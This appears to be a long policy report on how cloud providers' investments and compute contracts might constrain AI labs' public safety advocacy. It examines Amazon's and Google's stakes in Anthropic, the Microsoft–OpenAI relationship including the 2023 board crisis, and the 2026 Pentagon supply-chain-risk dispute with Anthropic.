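In March 2025, by contrast, the authority found that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI in 2019 and still had a high level of it, but had not since gained control of OpenAI's commercial policy. It therefore saw no new change of control to investigate. One consideration was that OpenAI had come to rely less on Microsoft for compute.

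The Microsoft decision is the clearest official finding that a cloud provider had influence over a major lab without controlling it. The finding concerns commercial policy, though, such as what a company sells and on what terms. A provider could have a lot of influence over a lab's products and none over its letters to lawmakers. The reverse is also possible, since a lab can change a letter much more easily than a product.

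### What Amazon and Google own in Anthropic

On November 17, 2026, the day before it priced its shares, Anthropic filed an amendment listing the stakes that Amazon and Google would hold after the share sale. The table combines figures from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* and Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026).

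| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in Anthropic | 14.7% | 13.7% |
| Share of the non-voting class | 33.9% | 31.6% |
| Votes from this stake | None | None |
| Ownership cap | 12% | 14.99% |
| Further funding promised | Up to $20 billion | Up to $30 billion, including $10 billion paid at the share sale |

Amazon made much of its investment through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If it exchanged all of them, it would own 23.8 percent of Anthropic. It has chosen not to waive its 12 percent ownership cap, so many of the notes remain unconverted, though they will still gain value if Anthropic's shares rise. Amazon's 14.7 percent stake is above the cap, possibly because the two percentages count Anthropic's shares differently, but neither report explains the gap.

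The non-voting shares, called Class N, have the same economic rights as the shares the public can buy. Anthropic says in its filing that they generally become voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon therefore can't vote these shares itself, but an unaffiliated buyer generally could. Amazon also has no seat or observer on Anthropic's board, so it lacks the access to board meetings that Microsoft once had at OpenAI.

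Even voting shares would not give Amazon control. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic designed the trust to have five independent trustees with expertise in subjects such as AI safety and national security. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Neither Amazon nor Google could replace Anthropic's management for backing a law they disliked.

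The stakes also make retaliation expensive for the providers. Each dollar of Anthropic's share price is worth about $1.9 billion to Amazon and $1.8 billion to Google. If a public dispute over compute lowered the price by a tenth from the $83 at which Anthropic sold its shares, Amazon would lose almost $16 billion on paper. That is more than Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon in an average year. A quiet delay to new capacity might not affect the share price, so the stakes discourage an open cut-off more than they do subtler pressure.

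Amazon's promised $20 billion may also give it influence over Anthropic, because Amazon releases the money as capacity milestones are met. If a milestone depends on Amazon finishing a data center, Amazon may have some say over when Anthropic gets both the chips and the money. The chips are probably the greater concern, since Anthropic has enough cash to manage without the next payment.

### Selling through companies that also compete

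Cloud marketplaces brought in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue both in 2025 and in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's sales through Amazon and Google were about $2.16 billion in 2025, according to Reuters. Marketplace sales rose to about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026, when Microsoft's marketplace was also selling Anthropic's models.

Anthropic argues in its prospectus that relying on the marketplaces is an advantage, because the three cloud companies' sales networks let it reach customers faster than any single organisation could. The growth in sales supports that claim. Under this arrangement, Amazon and Google also collect payment from many of Anthropic's customers. A business that buys Claude through Amazon may have a contract and a billing account with Amazon, and may find it easier to adopt another model in the same marketplace than to open a new account with Anthropic.

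The prospectus warns generally about conflicts of interest with these partners. It also warns that cloud providers can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which could affect how they allocate compute.

Suppose Google learns from marketplace sales that banks are moving from its Gemini models to Claude. Its cloud business would gain from the Claude sales, but its AI business would lose customers. Google could respond by giving Gemini more of its next supply of chips, leaving less new capacity for Anthropic for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's views on regulation. The warning is therefore good evidence that Anthropic sees a commercial conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence that the company fears punishment for what it says.

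The providers earned about $1.3 billion in fees on these sales in the first half of 2026, if the rate Reuters estimated for 2025 still applied. That is a small sum for companies of this size, and a provider might give up some of it to protect its own AI models. It would be less willing to upset the businesses that already run Claude on its cloud, because they also buy other services from it.

### How a provider can have leverage without votes

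A provider's most useful leverage is probably its control over capacity it has not yet promised to anyone. The provider can offer its next data center to Anthropic, to another customer or to its own researchers.

Documents in the FTC study show that these choices were difficult even before the recent growth in demand. One provider complained internally that a few large customers were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips at steep discounts, which encouraged hoarding. Another document, from 2023, described a growing number of startups that the provider could not serve because they needed chips for short periods and could not commit to long contracts. A provider that wanted to punish a lab could give it fewer chips than it asked for and say that other customers needed them. The lab might not know the real reason, and an outside investigator would have trouble proving it.

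Contract renewal gives a cloud provider less leverage over Anthropic than over a lab with short contracts. Google and Amazon can't credibly threaten this year to refuse renewals that are due in seven and ten years. They could threaten to withhold an expansion, which may worry a lab growing this fast almost as much.

Discounts could have a similar effect. The FTC found that some labs paid far less for compute than certain publicly advertised discounts would have allowed. Google publicly offered around 56 percent off some of its AI chips for a three-year commitment. The study did not compare the labs' prices with other large customers' privately negotiated prices, so it does not show that the labs received special favours. But a lab that had budgeted for a large discount would lose a lot if the provider offered a smaller one on its next purchase.

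One provider concluded that if a lab could no longer pay, the provider could recover its costs by selling the computing capacity to other customers or using it internally. The document was about default, but the same reasoning applies to a dispute. Ending the contract would cost the provider little if it could quickly fill the building with other work. A provider probably could have done that with a medium-sized order in 2023 or 2024. It is less certain for the enormous sites that providers are now building for Anthropic, especially those with Google's TPUs.

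A parity clause, which requires equal treatment across sales channels, wouldn't necessarily protect a lab from pressure through a provider's marketplace. In a list of requests quoted in the FTC study, one provider asked a lab for parity in release times, features, pricing, sales commissions and marketing. The study does not describe a matching duty on providers to promote a lab's models as strongly as their own.

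Finally, the large cloud providers publish standard acceptable-use rules that forbid illegal content and attacks on other computer systems, among other things, and allow them to suspend customers for serious breaches. A large lab may have negotiated more protection. Supporting a bill would not break these rules, so a provider would need another reason to suspend a lab. It might find one in the lab's research, for example if a model attacked an outside system during a hacking test. If the reason were invalid, the provider could owe damages on a contract worth tens of billions of dollars.

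### Three customers that lost cloud services

Cloud companies sometimes cut off customers at short notice. In late November 2010 WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, moved its website onto Amazon's servers while the site was under attack, and started releasing US diplomatic cables. Staff working for Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, contacted Amazon. Amazon removed the site on December 1. It denied that the government inquiry was the reason, and said that WikiLeaks had broken its terms by publishing material that it did not have the rights to and that could endanger people. WikiLeaks soon returned to servers in Europe.

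Amazon's suspension of Parler did more lasting damage. Amazon had sent Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence. On January 9, 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend its service the following night. Parler sued, claiming that its contract gave it 30 days to correct any breach. A federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service, partly because the contract appeared to allow a faster suspension. Parler didn't return until mid-February.

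Microsoft's action against an Israeli military unit was more limited. In August 2025 the Guardian and its reporting partners revealed that Unit 8200, an intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft opened a review, and in September it disabled some of the storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defense ministry, saying that its terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Its other contracts with the Israeli military continued. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved its data out of Microsoft's European data center soon after the first article.

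These cases show that a contract does not guarantee continued service, that a customer may have very little time to react, and that a court may not help quickly enough. An AI lab would be worse off than WikiLeaks, which only needed a website host, because no ordinary web host could take over the training of a frontier model.

But none of these customers lost service for criticising its provider or supporting a law that the provider opposed. In each case the provider objected to what the customer was doing on its servers, which had already drawn attention from politicians, journalists or the provider's employees. WikiLeaks and Parler were also small customers. Anthropic is worth far more to Amazon, both as a customer and as an investment, and suspending it would interrupt service for companies that use Claude through Amazon's marketplace.

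The Microsoft case is the closest of the three to a dispute with a major lab, because the customer was part of a large and valuable government client. Microsoft withdrew particular services and kept the rest of the relationship. If a cloud provider retaliated against a lab, it would probably do something similarly limited, such as delaying one site. The three cases suggest that a total cut-off is technically and legally plausible, but they give little reason to expect one in response to safety advocacy.

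### Clauses about public statements

A contract could restrict a lab's speech directly. A non-disparagement clause would forbid the lab from criticising the provider, and a publicity clause might require the provider's approval before the lab mentioned their relationship. Neither clause would normally prevent the lab from supporting a law, unless the lab cited the provider as an example of why the law was needed.

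The published part of the FTC's chapter on contract terms describes neither kind of restriction on a lab, but it shows that the companies negotiated over publicity. One agreement provided for the lab to call its partner its primary cloud provider, and another provider wrote that its association with a lab had attracted customers. A provider that benefits from a lab's name has a reason to care what the lab says about it. The redacted passages could contain further terms, and because the FTC was studying competition, its staff may have had no reason to mention a clause on criticism.

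Cloud contracts commonly include some restrictions on publicity. Amazon's standard customer agreement, for example, has for years limited what customers may announce about the agreement and their use of Amazon's services. A lab with a negotiated contract may have different terms.

There appears to be no public record of a clause that stops Anthropic from criticising a cloud provider or requires it to seek approval for its policy positions. This is weak evidence that none exists, because US securities rules require companies to file certain important contracts but let them black out terms that are both immaterial to investors and normally confidential. A promise not to criticise Amazon might well count as immaterial in a contract worth $110 billion.

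## Case report: Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

From 2019 until January 2025, Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider and its largest investor. If dependence on a provider restrains a lab, the effect should be easiest to see in this case. The record is also unusually detailed because Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, sued both companies, and their executives testified in the spring of 2026.

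### What each company got from the agreements

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, testified that the founders realised in 2017 that they needed "a big computer", after an OpenAI program beat an elite player at a video game (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. The two companies agreed to build supercomputers together on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to the announcement quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2026).

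Microsoft invested again in 2021 and added $10 billion in 2023, bringing its total to $13 billion. In return it received an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, though OpenAI kept the right to sell its own products. Microsoft could also place 20 of its employees at OpenAI full-time and take part in "major decisions" that affected how it commercialised the technology. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board gave the target return as $92 billion, rising by 20 percent a year from 2025 (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

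One clause protected OpenAI by excluding artificial general intelligence (AGI) from Microsoft's commercial rights. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In principle, OpenAI could have ended Microsoft's rights by declaring that it had built AGI.

If press reports are right, the 2023 agreement made this much harder. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate all the profit owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. By then Microsoft could expect to receive everything it was entitled to.

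The clause also gave Microsoft a financial interest in how OpenAI described its progress. A warning that AGI was near might strengthen the case for regulation, but would also suggest that Microsoft's rights might soon end. The clause doesn't seem to have silenced OpenAI's leaders, who often gave such warnings.

### The disputed GPT-4 test in India

In 2021 the two companies set up a process for reviewing powerful models before release, run by a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft says this was well before any law required such a review, and that GPT-4 went through the process. Former OpenAI staff say Microsoft had already tested GPT-4 on the public in India without the board's approval.

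Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, said in a June 2024 New York Times article, republished by the NZ Herald, that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and colleagues told him that Microsoft had not obtained approval. He said the safety board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

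Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied this. He said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. Some of the confusion may come from older tests. Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using earlier models.

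Later reporting supports Kokotajlo's account. An April 2026 New Yorker investigation, summarised by Madhyamam, found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Tasha McCauley, then on OpenAI's board, heard about the test informally after a board meeting. Microsoft reportedly confirmed the test in the end, despite its spokesman's denial.

If this account is right, OpenAI objected in private, Microsoft ignored the objection, and OpenAI did not complain in public. Something similar may have happened in early 2023. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service* reports that OpenAI warned Microsoft against launching Bing's chatbot too soon. To an outsider, anticipatory restraint would look like private objection followed by public silence.

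But OpenAI had other reasons to say nothing. It was preparing to launch GPT-4, and a public row over safety would have hurt its own product. Companies also rarely publicise a partner's breach of a private agreement. Former staff were discouraged from speaking too, because under OpenAI's standard exit papers they risked losing their shares if they criticised the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI dropped the requirement in 2024 and said it had never taken anyone's shares back. The exit papers protected OpenAI's reputation, so they would have discouraged criticism whoever supplied its compute.

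### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The Indian test was one reason OpenAI's directors worried about Altman, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). The nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit subsidiary, and OpenAI's charter told the directors to put humanity's interests before investors'. Most of the directors owned no shares in the company.

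Another source of conflict was a paper that one director, Helen Toner, co-wrote in October 2023 while working at a Georgetown University research center. It compared OpenAI's safety practices unfavourably with Anthropic's, crediting Anthropic with holding back its chatbot and criticising OpenAI for adding to the hype around AI by releasing ChatGPT.

Altman confronted Toner, who defended the paper but later apologised to the board for not anticipating how people might read it. Altman then approached other directors about replacing her. McCauley testified that Altman misled one of them by claiming McCauley wanted Toner removed. A person familiar with Altman's view said he had been clumsy but had not tried to manipulate anyone.

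Altman tried to remove a director after she published criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. There is no sign that Microsoft was involved. Altman had his own reason to object, because criticism from a director could embarrass OpenAI no matter which company supplied its cloud computing.

The crisis itself lasted five days:

- **Friday, November 17, 2023.** Four of the six directors voted to dismiss Altman, relying partly on a report in which Sutskever accused him of "a consistent pattern of lying". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, found out minutes before the announcement. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned.
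- **Saturday, November 18.** Microsoft's lawyers drew up papers for a new company that could house OpenAI's staff.
- **Sunday, November 19.** The directors chose a new chief executive from outside. That night Nadella invited Altman and Brockman to run a new lab inside Microsoft, with as many resources as they wanted, and they accepted.
- **Monday, November 20.** Nearly all of OpenAI's employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter that threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him and Brockman. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, promised them jobs at matching pay.
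- **Tuesday, November 21.** Altman and Microsoft's executives discussed possible new directors by text message. OpenAI announced his return that night. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

### How much Microsoft's offer mattered

Microsoft clearly did not control OpenAI's board on November 17, when the directors dismissed Altman without consulting the company, which supplied OpenAI's compute and most of its money. Nadella testified that someone should have called him first because Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

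Microsoft had more influence over the next four days. Toner testified that its job offer "changed the calculus" for the directors, because it made the employees' threat to leave much more believable. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the chips that ran its models, so the staff could probably have resumed their work there sooner than anywhere else.

Microsoft could also have made a more direct threat, to withhold the billions it had pledged to OpenAI but not yet paid. Press accounts that rely on insiders say its executives considered using this money as leverage. The FTC found that partnerships of this kind required labs to spend much of a provider's investment on that provider's cloud, so withholding the money could also have left OpenAI with less compute. But no witness appears to have testified that Microsoft threatened to withhold the money or to cut off OpenAI's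 servers.

The employees' shares are a rival explanation. Brockman's were worth about $30 billion in 2026 and Sutskever's about $7 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. OpenAI was worth roughly a tenth as much in 2023, but large shareholders still had a strong reason to keep the company together. Less is known about ordinary employees' holdings, though press reports at the time said staff were about to sell shares in a deal that the crisis put in doubt. Money can't explain everything, since Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman despite his stake. He testified that he changed his mind because he feared OpenAI would be destroyed.

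Many employees were also loyal to Altman, but fewer supported him without reservation than the letter suggests. TheZvi recounts in *OpenAI #8* that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI later fired, agreed that the directors should resign but didn't sign, partly because the letter didn't demand independent replacements.

The board also explained itself badly. It said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" but gave no examples, even to Nadella. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the decision had nothing to do with safety. Mira Murati, whom the board had appointed interim chief executive, testified that it "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and that OpenAI had been close to collapse (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

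Shares, loyalty and the board's silence can explain why the staff wanted Altman back, and Microsoft's offer helps explain why the directors believed the staff would leave. Nadella testified that employees were already planning to quit, and that he made the offer partly to stop them from joining Google or Musk's company, xAI. If they were already planning to quit, the directors might have given in without the offer, though probably more slowly.

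Nadella also had good reason to fear losing OpenAI's staff, because Microsoft had just built its AI assistants for Word, Excel and other products on the lab's models. This mutual dependence led Microsoft to act quickly to keep the staff together, but not to defer to OpenAI's board.

Microsoft then had some say over who replaced the departing directors. GeekWire reports that a version of the November 21 text messages shown at the trial revealed many of the candidates' names, which an earlier release had hidden. Nadella opposed two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to companies that competed with Microsoft in AI. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board in 2024. But Larry Summers joined the board even though Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had called him too risky. Nadella pointed out that OpenAI's board could have ignored his advice and that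 Altman had started the conversation.

None of Nadella's candidates had a background in AI safety. Asked why, he said he hadn't thought safety was the problem, and that the board needed people mature enough to keep OpenAI from blowing up. OpenAI later added Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs its safety committee, to the board. But in November 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of compute, was helping to choose who would oversee the lab's safety decisions, and it was looking mainly for business experience.

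The court did not settle how much influence Microsoft had. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its charitable duties. The witnesses also had interests of their own. Toner had lost her board seat, and Nadella was defending Microsoft against a claim for as much as $150 billion.

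The crisis is strong evidence that a provider can affect who runs a lab, even without votes on its board. It is much weaker evidence about safety advocacy, because the directors and Microsoft were not arguing about a law or OpenAI's public statements. Toner and McCauley became more outspoken after they left, arguing in the Economist in May 2024 that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself (Fortune, 2024).

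### OpenAI finds other providers

OpenAI soon wanted more compute than one partner was willing to supply. Altman testified that after ChatGPT's release "it became clear to us we would need a lot more compute", according to Lopatto (2026). When Microsoft gave up its exclusivity in January 2025, it kept the right to match other providers' offers.

In October 2025 OpenAI restructured. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the for-profit company with a 26 percent stake, while Microsoft received 27 percent. Microsoft lost its right to match rival offers for compute, but OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Nolan (2025) judged in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* that Microsoft had won substantial concessions.

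The restructuring also weakened the AGI clause, because an independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Accounts of the trial differ on when Microsoft gained rights to technology developed after AGI. Luciano-Adams dates the change to the 2023 agreement, and Piedmont Exedra to 2025. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that Microsoft's exclusive rights would continue only until AGI, so at least part of the limit was still in force then.

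OpenAI meanwhile signed contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. When OpenAI enlarged its Amazon contract in February 2026, Amazon also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, as Index.vn reports. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the arrangement but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). OpenAI had defied its oldest provider with a great deal of money at stake, and there is no sign that it lost any compute as a result.

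The two companies amended their agreement again on April 27, 2026. OpenAI (2026) lists the main terms:

- Azure remains OpenAI's primary cloud, and new products normally appear there first, but OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud provider.
- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, whatever progress its technology makes.

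The last term appears to have ended the AGI clause. OpenAI lost a right it might have used against Microsoft, but it no longer has to consider how a statement about AGI would affect the contract. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) reports that the revenue share is 20 percent.

OpenAI's reported commitments to Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon total about $688 billion, and Microsoft's share is a little over a third. Microsoft has therefore lost much of its power to harm OpenAI by withholding compute, though it could still harm OpenAI in other ways. *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), published by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner four days before the April amendment, argued that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology and the links between their products would keep the companies closely tied even as OpenAI used more cloud providers.

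OpenAI also owes cloud companies as a group far more than it did in 2023, so having several providers would not help it much if it wanted to support a rule that most of them disliked.

### OpenAI's positions on national rules

OpenAI changed its public position on national regulation at least twice during these years.

| Date | OpenAI's compute | Position on national rules |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Microsoft is the exclusive cloud provider | Altman asks the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models |
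| March 2025 | Exclusivity ended two months earlier | OpenAI proposes voluntary cooperation with the federal government, and asks it to override state AI laws |
| September 2026 | Several large providers | OpenAI calls for mandatory national safety rules |

In 2023, when Microsoft was its only cloud provider, OpenAI asked for strict rules. That May, its leaders also proposed an international agency to inspect the most powerful AI projects, and suggested tracking compute to help it do so. OpenAI asked for much lighter rules soon after it gained the right to use other providers. If dependence on Microsoft had been holding back OpenAI's advocacy, that advocacy should have been weakest in 2023 and grown stronger as the dependence eased.

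OpenAI's support for licensing is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because Microsoft also came out in favour of licensing that month. Licensing might also have helped both companies by making it harder for smaller rivals to compete. OpenAI's support shows that a lab with a single cloud provider can ask for regulation, but not that it would do so if the provider objected.

The change of administration is an obvious explanation for OpenAI's softer position in 2025. Microsoft gave up exclusivity in the same week that Donald Trump returned to the White House, and the new administration wanted fewer restrictions on AI companies. OpenAI was responding to a White House request for proposals, and it would have had reason to ask for less regulation regardless of who supplied its compute.

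In September 2026, less than five months after the April amendment, OpenAI called for mandatory rules, Reuters reported. The timing alone does not establish a connection, because much else had changed. OpenAI's models were far more capable, and that summer it had paused some of its training because of safety problems with its own agents, which senators were also asking about. A company that expects regulation may ask for it early to shape it, and one national law may be cheaper to follow than many different state laws. Any of these could have changed OpenAI's position even if Microsoft had remained its only provider.

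The April 2026 amendment is also a poor marker of when OpenAI became less dependent on Microsoft. OpenAI had been free to buy new capacity elsewhere since 2025, and the amendment mainly changed how it could sell its products. The result of the comparison depends on whether the turning point is set at January 2025, October 2025 or April 2026, and there are only three policy positions to compare.

Internal records would be more informative than these dates. Drafts of OpenAI's policy proposals, or messages about them between the two companies' lobbyists, could show whether Microsoft asked for changes or whether OpenAI's staff made them in advance. The trial concerned charitable duties and the control of OpenAI, and the evidence made public there appears to include no such records about legislation.

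## Case report: the Pentagon's action against Anthropic in 2026

A government can pressure a lab by threatening the companies that supply it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the US military, and in 2022 the Pentagon chose them and Oracle to share cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion. If the Pentagon refused to buy from any company that dealt with a particular lab, each provider would have to choose between that lab and its own military business. The lab could lose its compute even if its providers had no complaint about the lab.

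The US government threatened Anthropic with almost exactly this in February 2026. The case is useful because Anthropic's position on safety suddenly put its providers' own business at risk, and some of what they did in response is on the public record. It can't show whether providers punish labs for what they say, because the threat came from the government.

### Two limits on the use of Claude

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, which it obtained through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could enforce these limits only as contract terms. It could not see how the Pentagon used Claude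 or shut down a model already running on military systems. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out this history in detail, mostly from undisputed facts.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He made his case publicly in a long essay in January 2026 and a New York Times interview in February.

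On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms within three days. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

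The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that "no contractor, supplier, or partner" of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately. The Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months.

### What a literal reading would have done

Renting out servers is a commercial activity, so Hegseth's post, taken literally, would have required Amazon, Google and Microsoft to stop supplying Anthropic or give up their military contracts. Anthropic had not yet signed with SpaceX, Nscale or Lambda, so it probably got nearly all its compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If all three had stopped supplying it, Anthropic would have lost their marketplaces and, more seriously, could not have trained its next model and could hardly have served its existing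 customers, even those who bought from it directly.

Having several providers would not have helped, because the ban applied to all military contractors. The same problem remains with Anthropic's larger group of suppliers. SpaceX is also a military contractor, and by November 2026 Anthropic's commitments to SpaceX, Amazon, Google and Microsoft came to as much as $397 billion, or about 44 percent of its total commitments. Only a supplier with no military business could safely have served Anthropic, and few of those have much spare capacity.

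Obeying Hegseth would also have been expensive for the providers. Anthropic had promised to spend $30 billion with Microsoft alone, more than three times the ceiling of the cloud contracts that four companies shared. But the military buys many other things from Microsoft, and a provider that defied him might have feared losing business with other federal agencies. It is hard to say which side each provider would have chosen.

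None of them had to choose, because the formal designation was much narrower. A letter that reached Anthropic on March 4 barred it from supplying products or services, directly or as a subcontractor, for purchases involving national security systems. A cloud provider might have to remove Claude from some of its military work, but it could still rent servers to Anthropic and sell Claude for other uses.

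Hegseth did not withdraw the post, however, and it worried Anthropic's customers. Law firms warned military contractors that they might be wise to reconsider their dealings with the company. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which was unrelated to defense. Many contractors started looking for ways to stop relying on Claude before any official had told them to. Their response resembles anticipatory restraint, but in purchasing rather than speech.

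### Two laws and two opposite rulings

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Struck down on August 27, 2026 | Upheld on September 25, 2026, by two votes to one |
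| Position in November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

Anthropic sued in California on March 9. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under the first statute. Her ruling did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and left it free to switch to other suppliers by lawful means (Lin, 2026).

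Her final judgment in August went further, finding that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also held that § 3252 concerns covert sabotage and doesn't apply to a supplier that openly disagrees about a contract. Her evidence included a memo in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, justified the designation partly by Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

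The government conceded in court that no statute authorised the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. It asked Lin to assume that Hegseth couldn't have meant his words literally, since he had no power to issue such an order. She refused because, in her view, the post had legal consequences as soon as he published it, and the Pentagon could have enforced it quietly by not giving new contracts to companies that ignored it. At a hearing in March, the government's lawyers had also declined to accept an injunction against that part of the post. A cloud provider reading the post in early March therefore had good reason to think the ban was unlawful, but no assurance that the Pentagon would not act on it.

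The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government. On April 8, three judges declined to suspend the designation under the second statute, in an order excerpted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during an active conflict.

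In September the court upheld that designation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. The majority reasoned that § 4713 does not require hostile intent, and that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company has no access to the model afterwards. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the judges distinguished the California ruling, which concerned a narrower statute, rather than rejecting it.

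The two courts disagree about why the government acted. The majority in Washington held that the reason for the designation was Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its advocacy. On that account, Anthropic could have avoided the designation by signing, while still saying whatever it liked about AI safety. Lin pointed out that the same limits had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude and granted Anthropic security clearances, and that Hegseth didn't mention a supply-chain risk until after the dispute had become public. If she is right, Anthropic's public criticism was a major reason for the punishment.

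On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

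National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises military contractors to treat the surviving designation as an active requirement for now. Mondaq adds that they need to remove Claude only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. The designation covers what contractors supply to the Pentagon, so it does not stop Amazon, Google or Microsoft from renting servers to Anthropic.

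### What the cloud providers did

Microsoft filed a friend-of-the-court brief supporting Anthropic the day after the lawsuit began. Microsoft (2026) asked the court to temporarily block the designation for existing contracts. The company had built Claude into products it sold to the Pentagon and other customers. It complained that the Pentagon had given itself six months to switch, while contractors had to start at once to search their products for Claude, redesign some of them and perhaps renegotiate contracts. Microsoft also objected that the government had never publicly used such a designation against an American company, and warned that contractors would now have to plan for the same thing happening to other suppliers.

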